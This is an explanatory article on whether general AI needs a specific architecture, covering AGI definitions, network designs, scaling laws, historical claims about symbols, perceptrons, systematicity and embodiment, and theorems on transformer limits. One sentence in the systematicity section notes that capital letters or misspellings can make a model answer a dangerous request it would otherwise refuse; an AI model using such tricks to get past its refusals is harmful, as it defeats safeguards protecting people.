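# Whether general artificial intelligence requires one particular architecture

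## What does it mean to say that general AI requires a particular architecture?

General artificial intelligence (general AI, or AGI) is an AI system that can do or learn nearly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A chess program is narrow because it can only play chess. The architecture of an AI system is its fixed design, which consists of its parts and how information passes between them. For decades, some researchers have held that general AI requires one specific part, such as explicit symbols, a built-in model of the world or a learner that never stops learning. Others expect the designs companies already use to achieve general AI, or think many designs would. The answer affects forecasts of when general AI will arrive. If a required part does not exist yet, more spending on today's designs will not produce general AI, and the date depends on when somebody invents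 that part.

### Architecture, training goal, data, size and harness

A system's results depend on its architecture, but also on its training goal (what the training process rewards), its data, its size (the number of adjustable values, or parameters) and its harness (the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls). Someone who sees only the results can mistake a change in any of these other factors for a change in architecture.

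*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) comes close to changing the architecture alone. It compares a standard language model with a version in which recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers (both kinds are explained below). At a nominal size of one billion parameters, the error score on mathematics was 0.622 for the standard model and 0.604 for the hybrid, though designs with the same nominal size can differ substantially in their true parameter count. The standard design's error fell much more between 600 million and one billion parameters, from 0.724 to 0.622, but larger models in such series usually get more training text too.

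The Chinese company DeepSeek changed a network's training goal without changing its layout. It took a finished network that predicted the next piece of text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rewards came from simple rules that checked whether the answer was right and the format correct, with no human-written worked solutions. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote unreadable text and mixed its languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

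In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained two 13-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and equal compute, changing only the data. One was trained on English text from before 1931 and the other on modern web text. The old-text model did worse on average and much worse at programming, but about as well on core language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the average gap.

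The harness can matter more than any of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same OpenAI model, at the same effort setting, scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another. The first harness carried forward only the notes the model chose to write, while the second kept the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condensed long conversations. Someone who saw only the two scores might wrongly attribute the difference to a new kind of network.

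### How the main kinds of network process their input

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called a vector.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, a design that lets each position in a sequence draw directly on the others through an operation called attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. It compares the query of position *i* with the key of every position *j*, turns the results into weights *w*(*i*,*j*) that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values, output *i* = Σ *w*(*i*,*j*)·value *j*. A small network then processes each position separately and passes the result to the next layer. In a model that writes from left to right, a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions. The last position yields a probability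 for every possible next token, the software picks a token, and the cycle repeats with the longer text.

A recurrent network reads the sequence one token at a time and carries a memory of fixed size. At step *t* it computes a new memory from the old memory and the new token: *h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t*−1), *x*(*t*)). The fixed size keeps the computation at each step small but forces the network to discard information. According to *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024), information usually fades as the memory passes from token to token. Hybrids such as Olmo Hybrid combine recurrence with attention. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) explains that attention looks up exact items while the recurrent part keeps track of a changing state.

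A convolutional network slides a small window along its input and applies the same calculation at every position. Each output depends only on nearby inputs, so, as *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) explains, designers have to stack many layers before the network can connect distant points. If each layer spaces the positions in its window three times further apart than the last, six layers with three-position windows cover 729 positions. The design suits images, where nearby pixels are related and a cat looks the same wherever it appears. Like every design, it learns some patterns more readily than others, a tendency called an inductive bias.

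*Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) compares how the costs grow, for a sequence of *n* positions and vectors of length *d*:

| Layer | Computation | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | *n*²·*d* | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | *n*·*d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional (window *k*) | *k*·*n*·*d*² | constant | log*ₖ* *n* |

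Attention therefore takes about *n*/*d* times as much computation as recurrence, where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is the vector length. With vectors of length 4,000, attention takes a quarter as much computation on a text of 1,000 tokens and 25 times as much on one of 100,000.

A diffusion language model fills in many masked positions over several passes instead of writing one token after another. LLaDA, the model in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), starts with a fully masked sequence and predicts all the tokens at once. It then masks its least confident predictions and predicts those tokens again, as *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes. With 100 positions and ten passes, it would keep ten tokens after the first pass, twenty after the second, and so on. The network that makes the predictions is a transformer that can use later tokens as well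 as earlier ones. "Diffusion" therefore refers mostly to a different training goal and order of writing, so a diffusion model's success would be only partly a success for a different architecture.

Researchers compare designs across sizes using scaling laws, which are fitted curves that give a model's error as a function of training compute, size or data. A common form is error = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵇ, where *C* is compute, *E* is the error that no amount of compute removes, and *A*/*C*ᵇ is the removable error. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by about a fifth. A rival design with 10% more removable error at every scale would then need about 2.6 times the compute to match the first, and this ratio is called its compute multiple. If the two designs have different values of *b*, the multiple changes with scale, and a small experiment can favor the design that does worse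 at large scale.

### Which tasks count as general

"General AI" has never had one agreed meaning. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions and proposes a scale on which "Competent AGI" matches at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. The system must be able to learn new skills but does not need a body. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and gives equal weight to ten mental abilities. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC tests, requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as a person does.

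If general AI only has to do desk work, its inputs and outputs can all be text, images and software commands, and a harness can store its notes. Physical work can also require speed. A robot cook has to react within a fraction of a second, so a design that reasons well but slowly could be capable of desk work but not cooking. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the idea of general AI at first included physical jobs like fixing a car, but most of the field narrowed it when robotics lagged behind.

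The question changes again if general AI must learn continually, that is, make lasting improvements from new experience after deployment. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new memories. On their scale, a system that keeps nothing from one session to the next can score at most 90%. Under OpenAI's definition, such a system might still qualify if employers could work around the forgetting.

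Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already are AGI against six families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts carry limited weight, but some disagreement is unsurprising because the definitions differ so much. Someone who says "general AI needs continual learning" may therefore be reporting a discovery about machines or just repeating a definition.

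### What a system must do and what designers must build in

A functional requirement is something a general system must be able to do, however it acquires that ability. An architectural requirement is a part or mechanism that designers must build in because training will not produce it.

Flight shows the difference between requiring a function and requiring a particular way of achieving it. Anything that stays in the air needs lift, meaning an upward force that offsets its weight. Birds flap their wings, but an aeroplane keeps its wings still and uses an engine for thrust, so flapping is not required. Even the functional requirement needs careful wording. If lift were defined as the force of air moving over a wing, balloons would not count as flying.

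Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) deliberately take a functional approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their list of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), describes what a system accomplishes but not how. People often confuse functional requirements with architectural ones. A world model, for example, predicts how an environment will change after a given action. It may be a separate component or implicit in a network that nobody designed to contain one. A model-free agent is trained to choose actions directly and has no separate component that predicts their results, but something that serves the same function may form inside it. A general system might therefore need to predict the results of its actions even if its designers don't need to add a prediction module.

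The harness, the software and tools around a model, makes the boundary of an architecture even less clear. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. Anyone who claims that general AI needs long-term memory should therefore specify whether a file of notes counts as memory.

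An ingredient can also be necessary either in principle or only in practice. It is necessary in principle if no system without it could be general, however large or expensive. It is necessary in practice if a system without it could be general, but would need more computing power than anyone could obtain. Nineteenth-century inventors had workable ideas for wings, but their steam engines were too heavy for the power they produced, so powered flight required a lighter engine in practice. Similarly, an AI architecture that needed three times as much compute as an alternative would be inconvenient, while one that needed a billion times as much would be unusable. A claim that an ingredient is necessary in practice can stop being true as computing gets cheaper. A claim that it is necessary in principle doesn't depend on the price of computing, but it needs something close to a mathematical proof.

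### How to test a claim of necessity

A single general system without ingredient X would disprove the claim that every general system has X. No number of successes with X can prove the claim, because the builders may all have used X out of habit or to save money. For some three hundred million years before the twentieth century, every heavier-than-air creature that kept itself up under its own power did so by flapping, but airplanes then showed that flight does not require it.

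The counterexample must actually lack X, with no hidden version of it in the network or the harness, and it must do the task rather than recall answers from its training data. People also dispute whether any existing system is general, so in practice the tests concern single abilities. Someone argues that a general system must do T and that nothing without X can do T. A system that does T without X defeats that argument, though another argument for X may survive. Morris and colleagues reason this way when they say that the success of transformers, which do not learn as people do, suggests that AGI does not require brain-like processes. But they rated the transformers of 2023 as only "Emerging AGI", so the inference was safe for the tasks those models could already do and a guess about the rest.

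Failures of systems without X also prove little, because the data, size or tuning may have caused them. A historical comparison between two designs is fair when it meets four conditions.

1. Both designs face the same task under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask for identical instructions, answer formats and access to tools when people and machines compete.
2. The measure is the same. Setting one company's 98.6% beside another's 62.7% would be a comparison of harnesses if the two had used different ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the point in its title.
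3. The compute is comparable, or a scaling law corrects for the difference. The two models of Levine and colleagues meet this condition exactly. Systems built ten years apart almost never do.
4. The tuning is comparable. Inventors may polish a new design for months and run the old one on default settings. The bias can also run the other way, since engineers have been refining transformers since 2017. Small details count: Levine and colleagues found that text from conventional scanning software gave 30% of the learning efficiency of text that people had transcribed, and that simple clean-up raised the figure to 70%.

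### The main camps

*Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) sorts approaches to AGI into four groups. Symbolic approaches work with explicit symbols and rules. Emergentist approaches rely on intelligence arising from many simple units. Hybrid approaches combine these two, and universalist approaches start from a mathematical ideal of a general agent. The current dispute is mostly among people who work with neural networks.

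One camp expects the missing abilities to come from more training. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself in a network that sees enough video, simulation and other data, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Yann LeCun wants a new architecture built around a world model, and left Meta to found a company to pursue it. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued for combining networks with explicit symbolic machinery. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the missing part is learning that continues throughout a system's life. Angjoo Kanazawa of Berkeley sees the language model as one component, an interface for language and common sense on top of a separate world model, in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start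 with world models*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) rejects the goal of general intelligence, arguing that people are specialists too and that the field should aim for fast adaptation.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, wrote at the end of 2025 that language models might reach AGI without any fundamentally new paradigm, and that "many radically different architectures" could probably reach it independently. The post gives little argument for the second claim, but each fair case of two very different designs reaching the same ability is evidence for it.

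## Which ingredients were called necessary before, and what became of those claims?

People have called certain ingredients necessary since the early days of AI, and some of these claims are old enough that we can check them against later machines. Four claims that shaped the field concerned symbols, layers, grammar-like structure and bodies.

### Physical symbol systems

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into structures called expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and delete expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in a way that depends on the object. An expression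 can also designate a process that the system can carry out. In a chess program, one expression might designate the knight on a certain square and another the procedure for moving it.

Newell and Simon called a physical symbol system necessary for general intelligence, meaning that any system with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They also called it sufficient, meaning that any physical symbol system, if large enough, could be organised to show general intelligence. They used "general" to mean the scope of intelligence seen in human action.

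Newell and Simon acknowledged that they had no proof. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs, including chess programs that had improved from barely purposeful play to competing with serious amateurs. As evidence for necessity, they cited people, whose step-by-step problem solving they had imitated with symbolic programs, and the absence of any equally specific rival theory. That absence was weak evidence, because a rival might not have been developed yet.

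Neural networks have since become the rival that the physical symbol system hypothesis lacked. Whether they refute it depends on what counts as a symbol. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) broadens the definition to include them. A symbol is an atom, something that has no smaller parts and differs from other atoms, and it need not stand for anything. Each node of a network is then a symbol with a number attached, and each link designates the process of multiplying by its weight. On this reading, neural networks are "hybrid" symbol systems, and their successes support a revised hypothesis that hybrid symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

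The revised hypothesis rules out almost nothing an engineer might try, because anything that runs on a digital computer contains distinguishable atoms. Newell and Simon intended a stronger claim. They called their hypothesis a "specific architectural assertion" and contrasted it with the weaker idea that a universal computer can run any computation somebody can specify.

It seems more useful to keep roughly the original meaning of "symbol" and look inside a trained network for symbols that nobody put there. Yang, Campbell and colleagues did this with Llama3-70B, an open language model, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They found a three-step computation carried out by attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer). Heads in the early layers turn words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each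 other. Heads in the middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in the late layers turn that variable back into a word. Given "dog cat dog" and then "sun moon", such a network can represent the pattern as A-B-A and answer "sun".

If other abilities work this way too, Newell and Simon were partly right, because a network that has learned its own symbols might still turn out to be a symbol system when analyzed. But the evidence from Llama falls well short of showing that it meets their full definition, which also requires that a symbol can designate any expression and that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions. Early AI's working assumption that programmers would have to supply the symbols and rules has fared worst. Even if general intelligence requires symbols, this is evidence that they don't have to be built into the architecture.

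### Perceptrons and the exclusive-or problem

An early alternative to symbols was the perceptron, a simple network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, asked what such machines could compute. Their perceptron runs a set of small tests on its input, multiplies each result by a weight, adds everything up and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold:

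*ψ*(*X*) = 1 if and only if Σ *αᵢφᵢ*(*X*) > *θ*

Here the *φᵢ* are the tests, the *αᵢ* are the weights and *θ* is the threshold. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold but not the tests.

The exclusive-or of two inputs is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Suppose each test looks at only one input, so that the machine answers "yes" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*, with each *x* equal to 0 or 1. The weights then have to satisfy four conditions:

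- Both inputs off, answer "no": 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first on, answer "yes": *w*₁ > *θ*
- Only the second on, answer "yes": *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both on, answer "no": *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must exceed *θ*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find any.

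Two extra units between input and output, called a hidden layer, solve the problem. The first detects whether at least one input is on, the second detects whether both are, and the output subtracts the second from the first.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ (on if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5) | *h*₂ (on if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5) | Output ("yes" if *h*₁ − *h*₂ > 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
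| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs are on. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of a university course, gives the general theorem that a perceptron can compute the parity of *n* inputs only if at least one of its tests depends on all *n*.

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron whose tests each cover a small area cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof relies on the same contradiction as exclusive-or. Suppose a long figure is in two pieces, and changing either end joins them, but changing both ends leaves two pieces. No test covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total. Each amount alone must lift the total over the threshold for the perceptron to classify the joined figures correctly. Both amounts together lift it higher still, so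 the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both ends changed as being in one piece.

Many readers of *Perceptrons* concluded that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert (1988) replied in *One AI or Many?* that the book had established serious limits only for one-layer machines, though he conceded that it had misleadingly suggested these machines were the heart of the whole approach. The theorems do not extend to deeper networks. According to the essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, a single unit can compute NAND ("yes" unless both inputs are on), and combinations of NAND gates can compute every logical function.

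The readers were not entirely to blame, because Minsky and Papert had also guessed, without proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile. They reported in their introduction that bigger machines and longer runs had usually not helped much with harder tasks.

Researchers in 1969 lacked a practical way to train hidden units. In the 1980s they adopted backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Papert describes a network from that period that learned exclusive-or in 2,232 repetitions. In each repetition, the network received one of the four possible inputs and feedback on whether its answer was correct. Papert wondered whether to be more impressed that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly.

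Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, and they rule out a family of designs in principle. Any replacement needs a unit whose value depends on all the relevant inputs together, and layers provide this because each one combines the results of the previous one. Minsky and Papert also held the broader view that learning at a useful speed requires a good deal of structure beforehand. The theorems about exclusive-or don't settle that claim, because it concerns how fast a system can learn.

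### Systematic thought

When neural networks returned in the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different objection. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In a symbol system, the two thoughts have the same parts and the same rules of combination, so a system that can have one can have the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that nothing in a network links the two abilities, because training could just as well produce a network that handles the first sentence and fails on the second. They concluded that networks could not explain the mind unless they merely implemented a symbol system. They were writing about human psychology, but the argument also applies to machines. If general AI must link abilities in this systematic way, and only built-in compositional structure can link them, then designers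 have to build that structure in.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that critics mostly replied either that specialised networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that people were less systematic. The debate had few agreed tests until Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published one called SCAN in 2018. It contains about 20,900 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. Recurrent networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on full commands for other verbs, such as "walk twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was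 20.8%. Griffiths and colleagues note that newer architectures did not solve the problem by themselves.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni took a standard transformer and changed its training to meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems to get better at learning. Each of 100,000 practice problems had its own invented grammar. The network saw a few worked examples, carried out some new commands, and moved on to a problem where the same words had different meanings. Because the meanings kept changing, only skill at combining words helped from one problem to the next. On a made-up language that was new to both, 25 people answered correctly about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. On SCAN's "jump" test, a network trained this way got fewer than 1% of commands wrong.

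That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that compositional structure must be built in, but there are reasonable objections. The practice problems closely resembled the test, so the network may have learned to solve only one family of puzzles. Lake and Baroni had also mixed typical human mistakes into the practice answers, which makes the near-identical scores less surprising. More seriously, they reported that the network failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences. It could put familiar parts into new places but could not produce sequences longer than those it had practised. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can add that they wanted an architecture that guarantees systematic thought, whereas this one depends on getting the right training. That seems a fair objection to the network as a model of human psychology, but it matters less for general AI, where a reliable ability is equally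 useful whether it comes from the design or the training.

Large language models are more systematic than the networks of 2018, even without special practice of this kind. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data. They still see a gap between networks and people, though it is smaller than ever before. For example, capital letters or misspellings can make a model answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

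The amount of data these models need is a bigger concern. People learn a language from roughly 10 to 100 million words, while language models learn from trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. Models trained on only as many words as people get are much less impressive. So built-in structure might still save a great deal of data, even if it is unnecessary in principle. Gary Marcus continues to argue for hybrid systems.

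The transformer may itself be partly a symbolic design. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to the use of addresses in a computer's memory. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested whether such features matter. They trained small networks from scratch on A-B-A and A-B-B patterns made of arbitrary tokens. To check whether a network was using abstract variables, they replaced its internal representation of one rule with that of the other and counted how often its answer switched to match.

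A transformer's answer switched only 5% of the time with two rules and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but 95% of the time with ten rules, and close to 100% with two rules and at least 500 tokens. More varied data made token-by-token shortcuts less useful, so the network learned the rule. Li and Webb then removed, one at a time, three features of the transformer that seemed to favor symbols. The rate stayed at 100% in two cases and fell to about 90% in the third. They also trained a plain network with no attention. Its answers switched 100% of the time in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer.

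The plain network had an easy version of the problem because every input was exactly five tokens long. It takes in all its tokens as one fixed block, so it cannot accept a sixth. The small transformers also learned only the first of the three steps found in Llama. Still, on this task varied data replaced a built-in bias toward symbols, and training took only about twice as many steps. The increase could be far larger on long inputs.

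### Bodies, and robots without models

Newell, Simon, Fodor and Pylyshyn all took thinking to be the manipulation of inner representations. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had denied this since the 1960s. He argued that a chess master or an experienced driver mostly sees what the situation calls for without following rules, using skills that come from having a body and living among other people. He thought nobody could write those skills down as rules, because applying a rule requires judgment about what kind of situation this is, and any rules for making that judgment would require judgment as well.

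Neural networks support half of this argument. They learned to recognise faces and write fluent prose without anyone working out the rules, which is roughly what Dreyfus would have expected of a machine that could do such things at all. But they did it without bodies. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Its training text came from people with bodies, so bodies may have contributed through the data, but GPT-5 did not need a body of its own to acquire those abilities.

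Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further than Dreyfus and tried to build machines with no internal model of the world. Brooks argued that a robot should keep looking at the world instead, because the world is "its own best model" and is always up to date. The robots had several layers of control, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. The layers did not rely on a central map. In 1991 Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning should be fairly simple to add once a machine can move and sense well, because animals with those abilities took billions of years to appear, while reasoning and language followed comparatively quickly.

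AI has developed in nearly the opposite order, with machines mastering written mathematics well before housework. But Brooks's method did work for some housework. From 2002 iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, sold vacuum cleaners that cleaned a room tolerably well without a map, by bumping and turning their way around it. Sweeping a floor does not require a map, but having one saves a lot of wandering. In 2015 the company introduced a model that builds one, so that it can clean in orderly rows and resume where it stopped to recharge.

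Sensing cannot replace a model when the relevant facts are out of sight or in the future, such as whether a shop will still be open when the robot arrives. Similarly, a recent theorem implies that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Brooks's case is strongest for fast physical reactions, where a robot that stops to consult a detailed model may act too late.

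### The bitter lesson

The moral people usually draw from this history comes from Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Researchers find it satisfying to build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, and this helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning. This happens because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that looks wasteful during one research project looks sensible a few years later.

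Sutton's examples come from games, speech and vision. In 1997 a program based on massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods had already beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only methods for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered.

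The lesson fits what happened to symbols and systematicity fairly well, since in both cases training supplied much of what designers were supposed to build in. It doesn't fit *Perceptrons*, because the perceptron was also a general learning method, and unlimited computation would not have let a one-layer machine compute exclusive-or. Even in Sutton's own account of computer vision, the winning networks kept some built-in structure, including convolution and certain invariances.

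When GPT-3 was new, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that even if the best solution to every problem is a general method that uses a lot of computation, it does not follow that any such method will solve every problem given enough computation. A plain network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, is about as general as a method can be, but Byrnes argued that no amount of computation would let it do what a transformer does. The plain network that Li and Webb trained did match a transformer, but only on inputs of five tokens.

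Byrnes's other example was tree search, which explores possible moves and replies before choosing one. Engineers programmed this search into AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. A recurrent network could in principle learn to imitate it, but Byrnes guessed that the network might run a million times less efficiently. Inefficiency on that scale would make built-in search necessary in practice for any task that depends on it. Byrnes has since told readers not to assume that the post still reflects Byrnes's views. Even so, while Sutton's examples are good evidence against writing human knowledge into machines by hand, they provide little evidence about whether a transformer, or any other particular learner, is general enough.

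## What can be proved about the limits of an architecture?

Minsky and Papert proved limits on what perceptrons can compute, and researchers have since proved comparable limits for transformers and recurrent networks. These theorems are the strongest evidence that an architecture cannot do something, but most of them apply only to a network that must answer immediately, without generating intermediate steps or using a tool.

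### What a network can represent and what it will learn

The universal approximation theorem, a positive result from the late 1980s, shows that a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. The method is similar to tracing a curve with a bar chart. A few units together make one bar, and more and thinner bars follow the curve more closely. However, the number of units can be very large. For a question about 100 yes-or-no inputs, the simplest construction uses one hidden unit for every input pattern that should get a "yes", which could mean 10³⁰ units. Nearly every kind of network in use has some version of this approximation property, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one design to another.

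Turing completeness is a similar idea for inputs of any length. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules, and it can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every such machine, given unlimited time and memory. Even simple systems that nobody considers intelligent can meet this standard. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, is one example.

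Results like these show that suitable weights or starting conditions exist, but not that training will find them. Training starts from random weights, improves them a little at a time, and may settle on a shortcut that works only for the training examples. Impossibility results hold for every training method, because they show that no suitable weights exist.

### The depth of a single pass

A transformer with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of computation before it produces a token, however long or difficult the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer's single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits, made of logic gates joined by fixed wires, can solve with a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length.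 The gates can compute AND, OR and NOT, or check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on.

The theorem assumes that the transformer stores each number in a few times log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, which is enough bits to label every position but far too few to store the whole text in one number. Some earlier proofs that transformers were Turing-complete relied on numbers of unlimited precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the limit is tighter when the number of bits is constant. A single pass then cannot determine, for inputs of every length, whether most of the inputs are on.

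Tracking five shuffled objects shows what a fixed depth can cost. Put balls A to E in positions 1 to 5 and swap the contents of two positions at a time:

| Instruction | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Someone who does one swap at a time has to remember only the current arrangement, which takes seven bits because there are 120 possible arrangements. A transformer in a single pass receives all the swaps together and has to combine them in a fixed number of rounds. Counting the swaps is not enough because their order matters. Reversing the first two, for example, would put E in position 1 instead of C. Tracking a light switch is easier because it only requires knowing whether the number of flips is odd or even.

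The computer scientist David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects through a sequence of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of problems solved by circuits whose depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer can do this in one pass for every sequence of swaps. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but nobody has proved it.

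*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that more useful tasks contain the same problem, such as running Python code or following who holds which coin in a story. It also appears in chess when the record gives only the starting and ending square of each move. Ordinary chess notation, which names the piece, may make the task easier.

Despite this limit, a 100-layer network could in principle combine a million swaps. It would combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes only about 20 rounds, so the network could spend five layers on each. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their theorem applies only to large enough inputs and that transformers may solve short cases easily.

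Training may add to these limits, however. In the 2024 experiments, networks had to track 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, and the researchers looked for the fewest layers needed to get more than 90% of sequences right. A simple recurrent network needed one layer at every length. The transformer needed more layers as the sequences grew, even on a different 60-element task that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Either transformers cannot represent a fixed-depth solution to that easier task, or training doesn't find it.

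### Writing down the steps

The 2022 theorem does not cover transformers that read their own output. When a model writes out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought, the growing text passes through all the layers again for each new token. A model tracking the five balls can write the arrangement after each swap, so each line depends only on the previous line and one instruction.

How much this helps depends on how many steps the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) found that a number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little. With steps proportional to *n*, a transformer can do anything a machine with a fixed set of internal states can do, including tracking the balls. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve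 in polynomial time, which include most of what people would call practical computation.

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine. The network has nowhere to store the tape, so it writes a log of every symbol the machine writes and every move it makes. To determine the current square's symbol, the network adds up the moves to get the machine's position, finds the machine's last visit to that square, and reads the symbol written then. The proof uses a simplified form of attention, but Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that transformers with standard attention are also Turing-complete if they can write an unlimited number of steps.

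*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives another proof, in which the model works through a circuit with *T* gates in about *T* written steps. In the paper's experiments, transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20% on combining rearrangements of five objects, no better than guessing a number from one to five.

Polynomial time can still be very long. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a billion written tokens, which would take nearly four months at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is likely intractable. Following 1,000 swaps, by contrast, takes about 1,000 short lines.

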